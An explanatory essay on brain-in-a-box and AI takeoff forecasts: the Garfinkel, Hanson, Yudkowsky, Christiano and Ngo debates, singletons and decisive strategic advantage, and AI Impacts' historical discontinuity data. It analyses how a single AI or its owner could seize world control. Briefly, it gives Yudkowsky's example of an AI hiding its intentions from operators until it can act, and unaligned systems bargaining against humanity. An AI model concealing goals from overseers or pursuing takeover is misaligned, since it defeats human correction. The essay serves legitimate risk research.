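# Brain-in-a-box scenarios: could one general AI system come to dominate after narrow AI has already spread?

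## The scenario, its terms and the argument in four steps

A brain-in-a-box scenario is a forecast that one AI system with roughly a human's general ability will appear abruptly in a world that has so far had only AI of limited scope. Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI have argued over versions of it since at least 2008. If a single system without rivals arrived with little warning, people would have few chances to notice and correct a mistake in its design. Whoever controlled the system, or the system itself, might also come to control everyone else.

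Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described the scenario in a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Lempel recorded the interview with him about a year before it was published in July 2020 as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). In Garfinkel's description, AI changes the world little for a long time. Then, within days or months, one system appears that can do more or less what a human mind can. Garfinkel saw no clear reason to expect such a massive jump in a single system's abilities, and he worried that the classic arguments about AI risk often involve one.

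He borrowed the phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate, in which Yudkowsky said he had stolen "a brain in a box in a basement" from someone else because he loved it. In his scenario, a small team of programmers gains some deep new insights, combines them with other scientists' published work, and works in private until it has built an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The AI then makes itself smarter, which makes it better at making itself smarter. Robin Hanson, an economist whom Yudkowsky called the strongest critic of the idea, described it as something very small becoming very big very quickly and outcompeting the entire rest of the world in the process.

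Garfinkel's version requires only that one general system arrive abruptly after a long period in which AI mattered little. It doesn't require a basement, a small team or self-improvement, so a company with the largest data centre on Earth could produce a brain in a box in this sense. The older, more detailed version still has defenders, including Byrnes (2025), who argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that he expects a sharp takeoff in one place even if the AI never rewrites itself.

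### Three pictures of how AI develops

A narrow system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or recognising faces. A general system can do, or learn to do, most of the cognitive tasks that a person can. Generality comes in degrees, so a system can fall between the two.

Garfinkel described two alternatives to the brain-in-a-box scenario. The one he spent most time on is smooth expansion, in which AI takes on some tasks each year that it could not do the year before. One year a program beats the best human chess player, and another year a program recognises certain images better than a typical person does. Individual systems also become broader, and they may act more independently and over longer periods. Eventually some system can, in principle, do anything a person can do. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that the day this happens might be something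 of an anticlimax. The system might already outperform people at most tasks by then, and it would exist alongside many other extremely competent systems, some broader and some narrower, after years in which AI had changed the world several times over.

The usual reply to the brain-in-a-box scenario assumes that abilities spread and broaden gradually, so that many companies and governments have strong AI at any given time and none is far ahead of the rest. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay comparing Yudkowsky's views with those of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, argues that the outcome of a gradual transition would depend on ordinary economic and political competition among many parties, with no single point from which anyone could steer it. The essay makes an exception for the American and Chinese governments and perhaps the biggest corporations. This exception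 matters because those actors are the most likely to own the first very general system.

In Garfinkel's remaining picture, very general systems never matter much. Specialisation often has advantages, in machines as in people, and he suggested in the interview that "maybe the optimal level of generality actually isn't that high." Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* had argued at length for a future of specialised AI services. In such a world, people might have superhuman tools for research, law, logistics and war, but no single system that could do all of these.

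These scenarios differ in how many rivals the most general system has. A brain in a box has none, while under smooth expansion the most general system has many near-equals. If specialised tools continue to outperform general ones, there is little reason to expect the most general system to be powerful.

### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

The crowd of near-equals is supposed to rule out a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent colonies in space lay within reach.

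The concept of a singleton is broader than world government, and it doesn't imply that the result is good. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine (one with abilities far beyond those of humans) so powerful that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. A singleton could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might stay almost invisible in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form a singleton, and he saw benefits in one that could stop arms races. He worried about a bad singleton because the whole civilisation would go bad together, leaving no healthier neighbour to overtake it or take in its refugees.

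This could happen in several ways. States could agree on a world republic, or whole cultures could converge on the same values. In the brain-in-a-box scenario, a single agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI, then uses its superiority to keep others from catching up.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The holder may use that position to create a singleton. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, notes that the advantage depends on the holder's situation, so a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. Similarly, an AI system that could have overrun the poorly defended computers of 2011 might meet stiff resistance in a world where banks, armies and laboratories already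 run excellent narrow AI systems. The spread of narrow AI gives a newcomer more tools to seize as well as giving everyone else more means of defence.

### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

People who discuss these scenarios often ask whether there will be a "hard takeoff", but the phrase is too broad. In a draft titled *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) coined separate terms for a jump to general AI and for rapid progress after that.

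*Sudden emergence*, an entry in the online wiki Issawiki, defines the term as a sudden leap from mostly inconsequential AI systems to extremely capable ones. In an explosive aftermath, AI improves extremely rapidly to superintelligence once the first highly capable system exists. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* notes that listeners often cannot tell which of the two a speaker means by "hard takeoff".

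Sudden emergence and an intelligence explosion can each happen without the other. An audience member at the 2011 debate gave a good example of sudden emergence without an explosion. He asked Hanson and Yudkowsky to suppose that a team in a basement builds an artificial human brain that runs at one billionth of human speed. The machine would need about 32 years to produce one second of human thought, so other teams would have ample time to catch up. Yudkowsky replied that he did not expect anyone to get to AI by copying the brain. He granted, though, that the first scanned brain might run at a thousandth of human speed or at a thousand times human speed, depending on the price of computing power when the scan succeeded.

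In the reverse case, AI takes over one kind of work after another for thirty years, until designing AI is the last thing people still do better. Then AI becomes slightly better at that too, and its abilities rise more in the next six months than in the previous thirty years. Progress explodes even though no single system leapt to general ability. Yudkowsky's basement scenario has both the leap and the explosion, while a world in which AI broadens steadily, before and after it reaches human generality, has neither.

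A jump is also different from fast progress. A jump, or discontinuity, is an advance far larger than the earlier trend predicts. Researchers such as those at AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, measure it in years of past progress. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a fully general system.) If the best score on some measure has risen by two points a year and one new system adds twenty points at once, that is a ten-year discontinuity. If scores instead rise by twenty points every year, progress is ten times as fast but there is no jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes the same distinction with Christiano's forecast. He expects that before AI is powerful enough to double world output in a year, there will be AI powerful enough to raise it by half. He guesses that the two stages will be years apart, but the forecast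 would still count as continuous if the gap were much shorter, as long as the intermediate stage came first.

The size of the jump and the speed of progress afterwards don't determine who ends up dominant, as Hanson argued in 2011. He said he disagreed with Yudkowsky less about how fast change might eventually become than about how local it would be at the start. In his view, steady improvement in self-improving software gives no single team a strong advantage. To get one, a team has to find an insight that makes its software vastly better than everyone else's at improving itself. If a hundred laboratories went through explosive progress side by side, the world would change enormously but might still have a hundred powers.

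### The exchange of July 2020

Soon after the interview appeared, Garfinkel invited questions on the EA Forum in a thread titled *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. Garfinkel answered a reader named Elliot, who had read the transcript and was not persuaded that a smooth transition makes a takeover by one system much less likely.

Elliot accepted, for the sake of argument, that the transition would be smooth and relatively slow, but wrote that it could still end in a singleton without a big discontinuity. In his scenario, people are already directing many powerful narrow systems when the first system arrives that is significantly more generally intelligent than a person. If that system were put "at the center of control of a bunch of narrow AI tools", the combination could plausibly be far more powerful than the same tools under human direction. He suggested that the first group to build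 such a system might be only months ahead of the second, and asked whether that would not be enough to pull away.

He argued later in the same comment that whatever directs a set of tools is part of the whole machine, so replacing that part with something smarter and faster makes the whole work better. The only exception he could think of was a general system that needed so much computing power that it left too little for the tools it was supposed to direct.

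Garfinkel began his reply by addressing the word "first". He wrote that if progress is relatively smooth, there is no clean distinction between narrow and general systems, and any line between having AGI and not having it is either blurry or a bit arbitrary. He thought machines might well come to manage large collections of AI systems, but he expected that to happen over time, "rather than happening in single go". He added that the smoother progress is, the harder it becomes to tell a story in which one group gets far ahead of the others, though he was unsure how "unsmooth" it would have to be for that to become plausible.

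The blurred line weakens Elliot's case less than it may seem to. Elliot needs one system to be well ahead of the rest, and that can happen on a continuous scale, just as one person can be a head taller than everyone else in a room without a sharp boundary between short and tall. The remark about gradual automation is a stronger objection. If companies hand over the direction of their tools bit by bit, first the scheduling, then the budgets, then the choice of projects, there is no single moment when one machine replaces human judgement at the centre of the whole economy. Many owners collect the gains from better direction over several years. One owner gets them alone only if its system is well ahead of what the others use for the same purpose.

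Garfinkel conceded a good deal about central control. He thought more general systems might well be better at managing other AI systems by overseeing how people build and deploy them and how they affect one another. He was not certain, because he could also imagine a narrow manager, such as a system that was good at dividing computing power among training runs and little else. Elsewhere in his answers, he agreed that highly discontinuous and centralised progress could make one political community much more powerful than all the others. He disagreed with Elliot about whether smooth progress could do the same.

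Elliot also worried about a risk that would remain even if no single system pulled ahead. Several groups might build general systems within a short time, and if those systems were unaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend), they would not necessarily hold each other in check. One might be better at growing or at sabotage, or they might reach a stalemate and strike a bargain at humanity's expense. Garfinkel agreed that this would be an existential risk. He wrote that endangered gorillas should not count on warring human communities to balance each other out.

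### The four steps

Elliot raised his objection in a few sentences in a comment thread, without setting it out as a formal argument. It holds only if four things are true.

1. A clearly more general system arrives while the AI around it is still narrow.
2. In charge of the existing narrow tools, that system far outperforms people in charge of the same tools.
3. Its lead over the next such system lasts, or grows.
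4. The system, or the group that owns it, can turn the lead into control of the world.

The original brain-in-a-box scenario depends almost entirely on step 1. The newcomer leaps so far above its surroundings that the available tools and the runner-up's delay scarcely matter. Elliot assumes only a small leap in step 1 and relies mostly on steps 2 and 3. The tools that others have spread through the economy multiply a modest edge in generality, and a head start of some months gives that edge time to compound. This makes his argument much harder to dismiss than Yudkowsky's, because good evidence against large jumps in technology does not count against it.

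Step 1 still needs support. Its second half, that the surrounding AI is narrow, is hard to reconcile with smooth expansion, in which systems broaden together and the second most general system is nearly as general as the first. The relevant comparison is therefore with that second system and the people using it, rather than with a chess program.

The same problem affects step 2. A general system might run a set of tools ten times better than unaided people could, yet have almost no advantage over a rival firm whose managers use an assistant released a month earlier. Central control lets one system dominate only if its competitors lack it, so the argument needs step 3 as well as step 2.

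The strength of step 3 depends on how fast systems improve as well as on how long the lead is. A lead is the time by which the most advanced developer or system is ahead of the next one. If systems improve by 20 per cent a year, a leader with a six-month lead is about 10 per cent better than its pursuer, which might win it some customers. If systems double in ability every two months, a leader with the same lead is eight times as able. Explosive progress after general AI emerges would therefore help Elliot's case a great deal, even if the emergence itself were not sudden, but only if the pursuer does not copy the leader's methods in the meantime.

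Step 4 leaves open who would be in control. The system might do what its owners want, in which case the singleton is the company or state that owns it, or it might pursue goals of its own. Bostrom's definition covers both cases, and a lead of the same size could make either possible.

Daniel Kokotajlo had argued along similar lines a year before Elliot's exchange, in an August 2019 post listed on the EA Forum, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. AI Impacts took nearly the opposite position, that one party arguably needs some large discontinuity to gain such an advantage. Both sides could accept the same forecast of smooth progress and still disagree about amplification, meaning whether a few months' lead and command of other people's tools can turn a small difference between two systems into a very large one between their owners.

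## Why general intelligence might arrive suddenly

Step 1 of Elliot's argument requires a clearly more general system to arrive while the AI around it is still narrow. A large jump in ability would produce one. In his 2020 interview, Garfinkel complained that the people who expected a jump had hardly written down why. The AISafety.com Reading Group, which meets online, answered him in *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*. The reply begins by objecting that a podcast suits critical analysis less well than a formal article does, but it includes two recorded presentations, 80 minutes in total, which have much the same drawback.

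The arguments for a sudden jump are scattered across blog debates, mailing lists and comment threads. AI Impacts reviewed several of them and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so." The best-known arguments concern human evolution, a missing insight and the supply of computing power.

### The leap from apes to people

The argument from evolution goes like this:

1. Humans split from the ancestors of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, and few genetic changes separate human brains from those of their chimpanzee-like ancestors.
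2. Humans have achieved vastly more than any other ape.
3. Small changes to the design of a mind can therefore make an enormous difference to what it achieves.
4. AI developers are also searching for better designs for minds, and will probably come across a change of this kind.

The conclusion is that AI will at some point leap from modest ability to something like human generality.

In a published transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky argues forcefully for this view, inferring from human evolution that "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side." Chimpanzees, in his estimate, have at least 95 per cent of human "brain tech" but not even 10 per cent of the human impact on the environment. Those figures are rhetorical, since nobody has a unit for either quantity. He attributes the gap to generality. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping flint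 handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, but the same brains turned out to be capable of nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy, which no ancestor had practised.

Yudkowsky was responding to *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), which accepts that the leap happened but doubts that AI will repeat it. Christiano argued that natural selection was not favouring technology, science or the accumulation of culture in chimpanzees, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. Even among humans, selection acts on individuals, who gain very little from passing knowledge to the next generation, although the group gains a great deal. Developers, however, want their systems to be useful at every stage, so they should find the easy improvements early. Christiano pointed out that features nobody is trying to improve often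 change abruptly in human technology too. For example, family cars began to accelerate much faster when manufacturers adopted electric motors to cut emissions.

Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, named this the changing selection pressures argument and asked whether it explains why other animals have so little culture. He gave very rough probabilities for three explanations: 45 per cent that natural selection didn't directly favour cultural skills in less intelligent species, which supports Christiano's view; 40 per cent that such skills are of little use until an animal is already clever and sociable; and 15 per cent that they are too complex for other animals to acquire. If either of the last two explanations is right, part of the leap came from the nature of intelligence itself.

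He supported the 40 per cent figure with experiments by Lewis and Laland on how skills pass from one individual to another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, a chain of copying lasts 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average before it breaks. That is 10 attempts at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent, and 100 at 99 per cent. A small, steady improvement in memory or attention can therefore cause a sudden increase in how much a group retains, even if natural selection favours the same things throughout.

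Ngo also suggested a thought experiment to isolate the disagreement, in which breeders selected, in each generation, the monkeys that seemed to be making most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect the monkeys to advance much more smoothly than humans did, because the breeders would be selecting for that progress from the start. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a leap much like the human one. Nobody can run the experiment, so the evidence from evolution can't settle whether the human leap was abrupt because of what evolution selected for or because of what it produced.

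Christiano's answer also holds only if developers don't overlook simple, powerful improvements for long. Ngo doubted this, because AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. He also suspected that nobody would have predicted that culture would benefit chimpanzees without first seeing an example. He added that developers often can't specify the ability they want, so they train a system on something easy to measure and hope that wider skills follow. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 this way, on predicting text. If training selects for a stand-in for the desired ability, a system's usefulness could change abruptly for the same reason that human technological ability did.

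A commenter replied to Ngo that what developers search for matters more than how skilled they are, and that even clumsy developers will make continuous progress if they keep judging AI by its usefulness. The argument seems right for the industry as a whole, where companies compare each new model with the last and abandon unprofitable methods. It is less persuasive for a single training run, where an ability that nobody sought can appear between one test and the next.

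Ngo gave a 50 per cent chance that simple changes could make chimpanzees much better at culture, and a 30 per cent chance that developers continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their systems. Another commenter thought Christiano's answer required both, and calculated that Ngo should be about 85 per cent confident that the answer fails (1 − 0.5 × 0.3). Ngo declined to go that far. His point was a reply to a reply to an analogy supporting one argument for rapid self-improvement, so he thought it should barely change anyone's overall forecast.

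### Culture and the "sharp left turn"

The people who built the first nuclear reactor had much the same brains as Stone Age hunters, but they also had a large inheritance of writing, mathematics and tools. If culture explains most of human achievement, the genetic changes that made humans good at culture only started a long process, and a single new machine would not repeat all of it by itself. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing during training, so they begin with much of the inheritance that humans took thousands of years to accumulate.

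In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted that AI would go through a change like the one that set humans apart from chimpanzees. At this "sharp left turn", AI systems would start to work very well in areas far beyond those they trained on, including areas that would let them reshape the world as humans do. He also predicted that their alignment would not extend to the new areas along with their abilities.

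Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, answered by describing how learning worked before culture. Evolution adjusted a species' genes over generations. Within each generation, a brain started almost from scratch and learned through billions of small steps, but nearly everything it learned was lost when the individual died. Once individuals could build on what earlier ones had learned, progress suddenly became much faster. Pope argued that this two-level process "would necessarily experience a sharp left turn" at that point.

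In Pope's account, AI training has no such structure. Developers adjust the network directly and keep what it has learned, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and slightly adjusting the recipe for the next learner. AI therefore has no equally large store of wasted learning for a new invention to recover, and Pope concluded that human evolution is a very bad guide to what training will produce.

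His explanation suggests where an exception might arise. A language model can work out something new while solving a long problem, but without some form of memory it loses the result when the session ends, much as an animal without culture loses what it has learned when it dies. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* proposed a related route to a fast takeoff, in which somebody gets language models, or similarly general systems, to learn stably on their own. At the time, repeatedly training a model on its own output seemed likely to stall or go wrong. The size of any jump would depend on how much learning models were still losing when the method arrived. Developers already recover some of that learning when they train a new model on an old one's successful work.

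Byrnes later reviewed the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* and found reasons for both reassurance and concern in an improved version of the analogy. He traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act autonomously and how much people will supervise them. Pope's reply is convincing about training of the kind he describes, where people choose the data and the adjustments. It gives less comfort about systems that choose what to study and learn from the results for months at a time. (Byrnes's separate argument from the brain's learning algorithm concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built yet.)

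### One missing insight

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, later collected as a book, Yudkowsky held that a few deep insights could take AI most of the way to general intelligence. The argument has three premises: general ability depends on a small number of principles, existing AI lacks at least one of them, and the other parts achieve little without it. If these are true, whoever supplies the last missing principle will see their AI's ability leap. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later model of AI progress, describes a world in which a single insight turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into "true intelligence", with no gradual progress in between.

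Hanson thought this view was wrong about where ability comes from. He expected AI to develop as industry did. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how gears helped people invent the steam engine, which helped them invent the railway, over decades or centuries. In Hanson's view, an intelligent system is a large collection of tools and knowledge, with no central trick. He admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand. A comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes the lesson Hanson believed Lenat had learned from an earlier program: "architecture is overrated; AIs learn slowly now mainly because they know so little."

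The same commenter took Hanson's position to imply that deep learning couldn't work, since each skill would need its own engineering. Language models are evidence against that part of his view, because one method, which a textbook can explain in a chapter, gives a system thousands of skills that nobody programmed separately. But they also support his emphasis on content, since the method achieves little until developers apply it to an enormous quantity of text. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about how compact the method could be, and Hanson about how much a machine would have to know. Neither result shows that one further principle is missing.

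Hanson had argued before the debate that most progress in AI must come from many little insights. Yudkowsky (1998) quotes the argument in a mailing-list reply titled *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*. If half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress, Hanson had written, somebody could list them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. But programmers obviously need years of reading and experience, he argued. Yudkowsky replied with a new result on evolution by a researcher named Orr, who had challenged the theory that adaptation consists of many tiny mutations. Orr found that the mutations responsible for adaptation fit an exponential distribution.

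In later writing Hanson framed the question as one of how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of the total gain comes from a few large advances. An exponential distribution is a useful test case. Suppose that *n* insights account for all progress, and that the sizes of their contributions follow that distribution. The largest one then supplies, on average, a share of the total equal to

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) / *n*.

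If there are six insights, the largest accounts for about 41 per cent of all progress. With a hundred, it accounts for about 5 per cent, and with a thousand, less than 1 per cent. Orr's result supports Yudkowsky's argument only if the number of insights is small, which Hanson denied. A distribution with a fatter tail, such as that of wealth, could still give one insight out of a thousand a large share of the progress.

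This calculation adds the insights together, which assumes that each has some value without the others. *AGI continues default trends* makes the same assumption when it models the world economy as the sum of a hundred equally important components. If one grew tenfold overnight, the total would rise by only 9 per cent. The essay contrasts this with flight and nuclear weapons, which depended on insights into relatively simple principles of physics.

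Yudkowsky's case is much stronger if the contributions of the parts multiply rather than add. An engine with 19 of its 20 essential parts doesn't produce 95 per cent of the power. In the 2021 transcript, Yudkowsky said the same of an AI system with 19 of 20 critical insights, and he gave DeepMind's AlphaGo as a real example. He said it contained little innovation relative to earlier AI, but it broke the trend in performance at Go.

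Yudkowsky's best illustration is the first nuclear reactor, because the physics is clear. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. If one fission causes *k* further fissions on average, and *k* is below 1, a single fission leads to 1/(1 − *k*) fissions in total. The same formula applies to chains of copied skills. When *k* is 0.9 the total is 10, when it is 0.99 the total is 100, and at 1 the reaction keeps itself going. Yudkowsky noted that an almost critical pile existed in Chicago an hour before the critical one, so continuous improvement in the design produced a discontinuous change in output.

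A chain reaction in AI would require a process that feeds on itself and a point at which it becomes self-sustaining. The usual candidate is AI that improves its own design, and another is AI that learns without supervision. Without such a process and threshold, the chain reaction analogy only illustrates what could happen.

Ngo raised a different problem with the multiplying picture, which is that people can supply whatever a system lacks. An animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive, but a program that writes excellent contracts and forgets its instructions every hour can still earn money for a law firm that reminds it. Human help makes a product with 19 of 20 parts useful, so AI's commercial value grows more smoothly, though perhaps its independence does not. When the last part arrives, the firm no longer has to wait for a person, and the system may suddenly work far faster.

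### Hardware waiting for an algorithm

A third argument does without a brilliant discovery altogether:

1. The ability of an AI system depends mainly on how much computing power its developers use to train it.
2. Above some level of computing power, existing methods produce a general system.
3. Developers can reach that level before people have exploited what the lower levels make possible.

If hospitals, courts and factories need ten years to adopt a new tool, and developers need two years to make a much better one, the economy will still look old-fashioned when a general system appears, because it will have barely used the weaker AI that was already possible. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2021, when he observed that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that approval and distribution took up the rest of the time.

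One objection is that premise 1 favours gradual progress. If ability rises with computing power, a system trained with half as much will be somewhat worse and will exist somewhat earlier. To skip the intermediate systems, a developer would have to increase its spending enormously in one go. Suppose the largest training run so far cost $10 million and a general system needs a thousand times as much computing power. At current prices, the developer would have to raise $10 billion with only the results of the $10 million system to show investors. Most investors would want to see the results of a $100 million system first.

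Premise 1 allows a sudden advance if the hardware already exists. In what is called a hardware overhang, computers become powerful enough for general AI before anyone knows the right algorithm, and the surplus computing power grows until someone finds it. If the price of computing power halves every two years and the algorithm arrives ten years after the hardware was sufficient, the money that once bought just enough computing power will buy 32 times as much. The discoverer can run many copies, or a larger and faster system, almost at once.

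Ngo asked how insight and computing power combine. If one can replace the other, steady growth in hardware smooths out irregular discoveries. If they complement each other, a discovery is worth more when there is more hardware to use it on, so a late discovery produces a bigger jump. His best guess in 2020 was that insight and computing power had shifted from replacing each other towards complementing each other, because researchers had stopped building so much specialist knowledge into their systems and were using ideas mainly to exploit computing power. He was very uncertain about this.

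However, a bigger increase in ability is not always a bigger discontinuity. Suppose that ability equals computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithm, and that computing power doubles every year. A discovery that triples the quality is worth about 1.6 years of ordinary growth, whenever it arrives. The jump gets bigger with time only if the discovery changes how steeply ability rises with computing power. If ability used to grow as the square root of computing power and now grows in direct proportion to it, the change is worth about 6.6 years of growth at the old rate when computing power is 100 times its starting level, and about 13 years when it is 10,000 times that level. The argument therefore needs an algorithm that makes better use of added computing power, rather than an ordinary gain in efficiency.

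*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* claims that a continuous takeoff is more likely if general AI comes soon than if it comes late. One reason is that a hardware overhang would have less time to accumulate. The spread of narrow AI reduces the overhang by keeping many computers busy, but it also increases the number of chips suited to AI, on which a better algorithm could run. The discoverer of that algorithm would still have to own those chips, rent them or break into them, so the overhang available to one company is much smaller than the overhang in the world as a whole.

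### The case for continuity

Christiano's main argument in *Takeoff speeds* concerns technology in general. It is usually easier to make a slightly worse version of something than to make the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version first. A system slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent AI would still transform the world, with almost as much effect on economic growth and military power. Companies and governments therefore have strong reasons to build it as soon as they can, without waiting for the better one. In Christiano's summary, before there is incredibly powerful AI there will be AI that is "merely very powerful." (His forecast about economic growth depends on the historical record, as do estimates of how often technologies jump.)

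Yudkowsky accepted that there would be a precursor but disputed the claim about its effects, arguing that a predecessor can contain 95 per cent of the ideas and have almost none of the influence. He asked where to find the company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10 per cent of Amazon's value, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because Amazon and Bitcoin won markets in which customers converge on the leader. They show that one competitor can take most of the rewards, not that online retailing or electronic payment suddenly became possible.

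That matters to Elliot, whose argument requires only that one system be clearly ahead. Progress can be continuous over the years and still come in steps. If the leading developer releases a model every six months, and each adds six months' worth of progress, each new model will be well ahead of that developer's last one on the day it appears. Christiano's argument does little to rule out a gap of this size.

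His argument also assumes that intermediate versions are useful, but some abilities are of little use until they are nearly complete. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that wants to act without its operators' knowledge. If it can conceal only 95 per cent of what its actions mean, it has a reason to wait, and the operators see a well-behaved machine. Once it can conceal everything, it acts, so its behaviour changes suddenly even though its ability grew smoothly. The example assumes that the system already has goals of its own, so it explains a sudden loss of control better than a sudden arrival of general intelligence. The assumption that intermediate versions are useful looks much safer for ordinary commercial work, because people can correct an imperfect assistant's mistakes.

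Gradual development also depends on each step making money. Developers may be unable to sell useful intermediate systems, for example because regulators forbid self-driving cars or because a hospital's purchasing rules take five years to change. Investors might then fund only the final product, hoping that a fully general system would get around these obstacles. This is less likely if narrow AI is already widespread, because customers are then already paying for AI of limited scope, and developers can expect to sell them a slightly broader system.

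Finally, many capable groups have to be looking for the next improvement. If there are enough of them, somebody is likely to pursue any easy gain quickly, and a rival will usually have something nearly as good. The condition fails if a government works in secret with resources that nobody else can match, or if almost everyone dismisses the approach that turns out to work. How crowded a field is also depends on how broadly it is defined. Few serious researchers were working on powered flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, although many people were working on balloons and airships. Similarly, thousands of companies could compete to improve one kind of AI system while a handful of researchers worked on another.

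## What the record of technology and of AI since 2020 shows about jumps

Arguments for a sudden arrival of general AI describe how a jump could happen but give little idea of how often technologies jump. AI Impacts collected historical data on that question between 2015 and 2020. AI's own record since then is also long enough to examine.

### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts illustrates its measure with computer chess. The strength of the best program rose fairly steadily from year to year, but in 2007 it rose well above the earlier trend. The extra gain equaled a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate, so AI Impacts counted it as a five-year jump.

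The full calculation also subtracts the time since the last record. If scores had been rising by two units a year and a new machine beats a five-year-old record by 200 units, that is 100 years of progress in five years, so the machine arrived 95 years early.

The method takes a good deal of judgement, because somebody has to decide where a trend begins and whether to extend it as a straight line, an exponential or some other curve. Even the chess figure isn't fixed. In a later summary, *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) put the most noticeable point in 2008, four years ahead of the trend, and remarked on how smooth the rest was. The choice of curve matters far more for the SS *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s. It was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early if they were following a hyperbola,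 which rises ever more steeply.

The size of a jump also depends on how quickly the field was improving before it. By this method the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of its time, mainly because people had built nothing much taller than the largest pyramid for more than 4,000 years. In a field that improves quickly, an equally large advance would be only a few years early.

### Ten large jumps in the history of technology

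AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. The researchers found a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate in 20 trends, and one equal to at least a hundred years in 15. They looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps and took suggestions from the public, so these shares are a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are in technology generally.

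Many of these came from patchy data, where a large deviation was not very surprising. After the researchers set aside the doubtful cases, ten events remained that were clearly more than a century ahead of an earlier trend. Twelve of the trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one of these ten events.

| Event | What it improved | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
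| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
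| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Several of these machines were much less useful than their records suggest. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record known to the researchers was about one mile, but it wore out its barrels and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. A ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons changed world politics, though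 AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

The totals show the same pattern. Counting doubtful cases, 32 of the 39 jumps of a century or more were in the sixteen trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size or a tower's height. None were in the six trends that measured something close to a product's main purpose, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day. Six trends are too few to prove much, but the result fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother where many people are trying to improve the thing being measured.

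### Thresholds, and new kinds of machine in old contests

Aircraft broke the speed record for crossing the Atlantic by a wide margin, although they had improved gradually. Grace attributes the size of the jump to the short range of early aeroplanes. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, and would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed. But early aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet. Their speed and range both grew for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record, until a modified bomber flew the whole distance and all the gains in speed counted at once.

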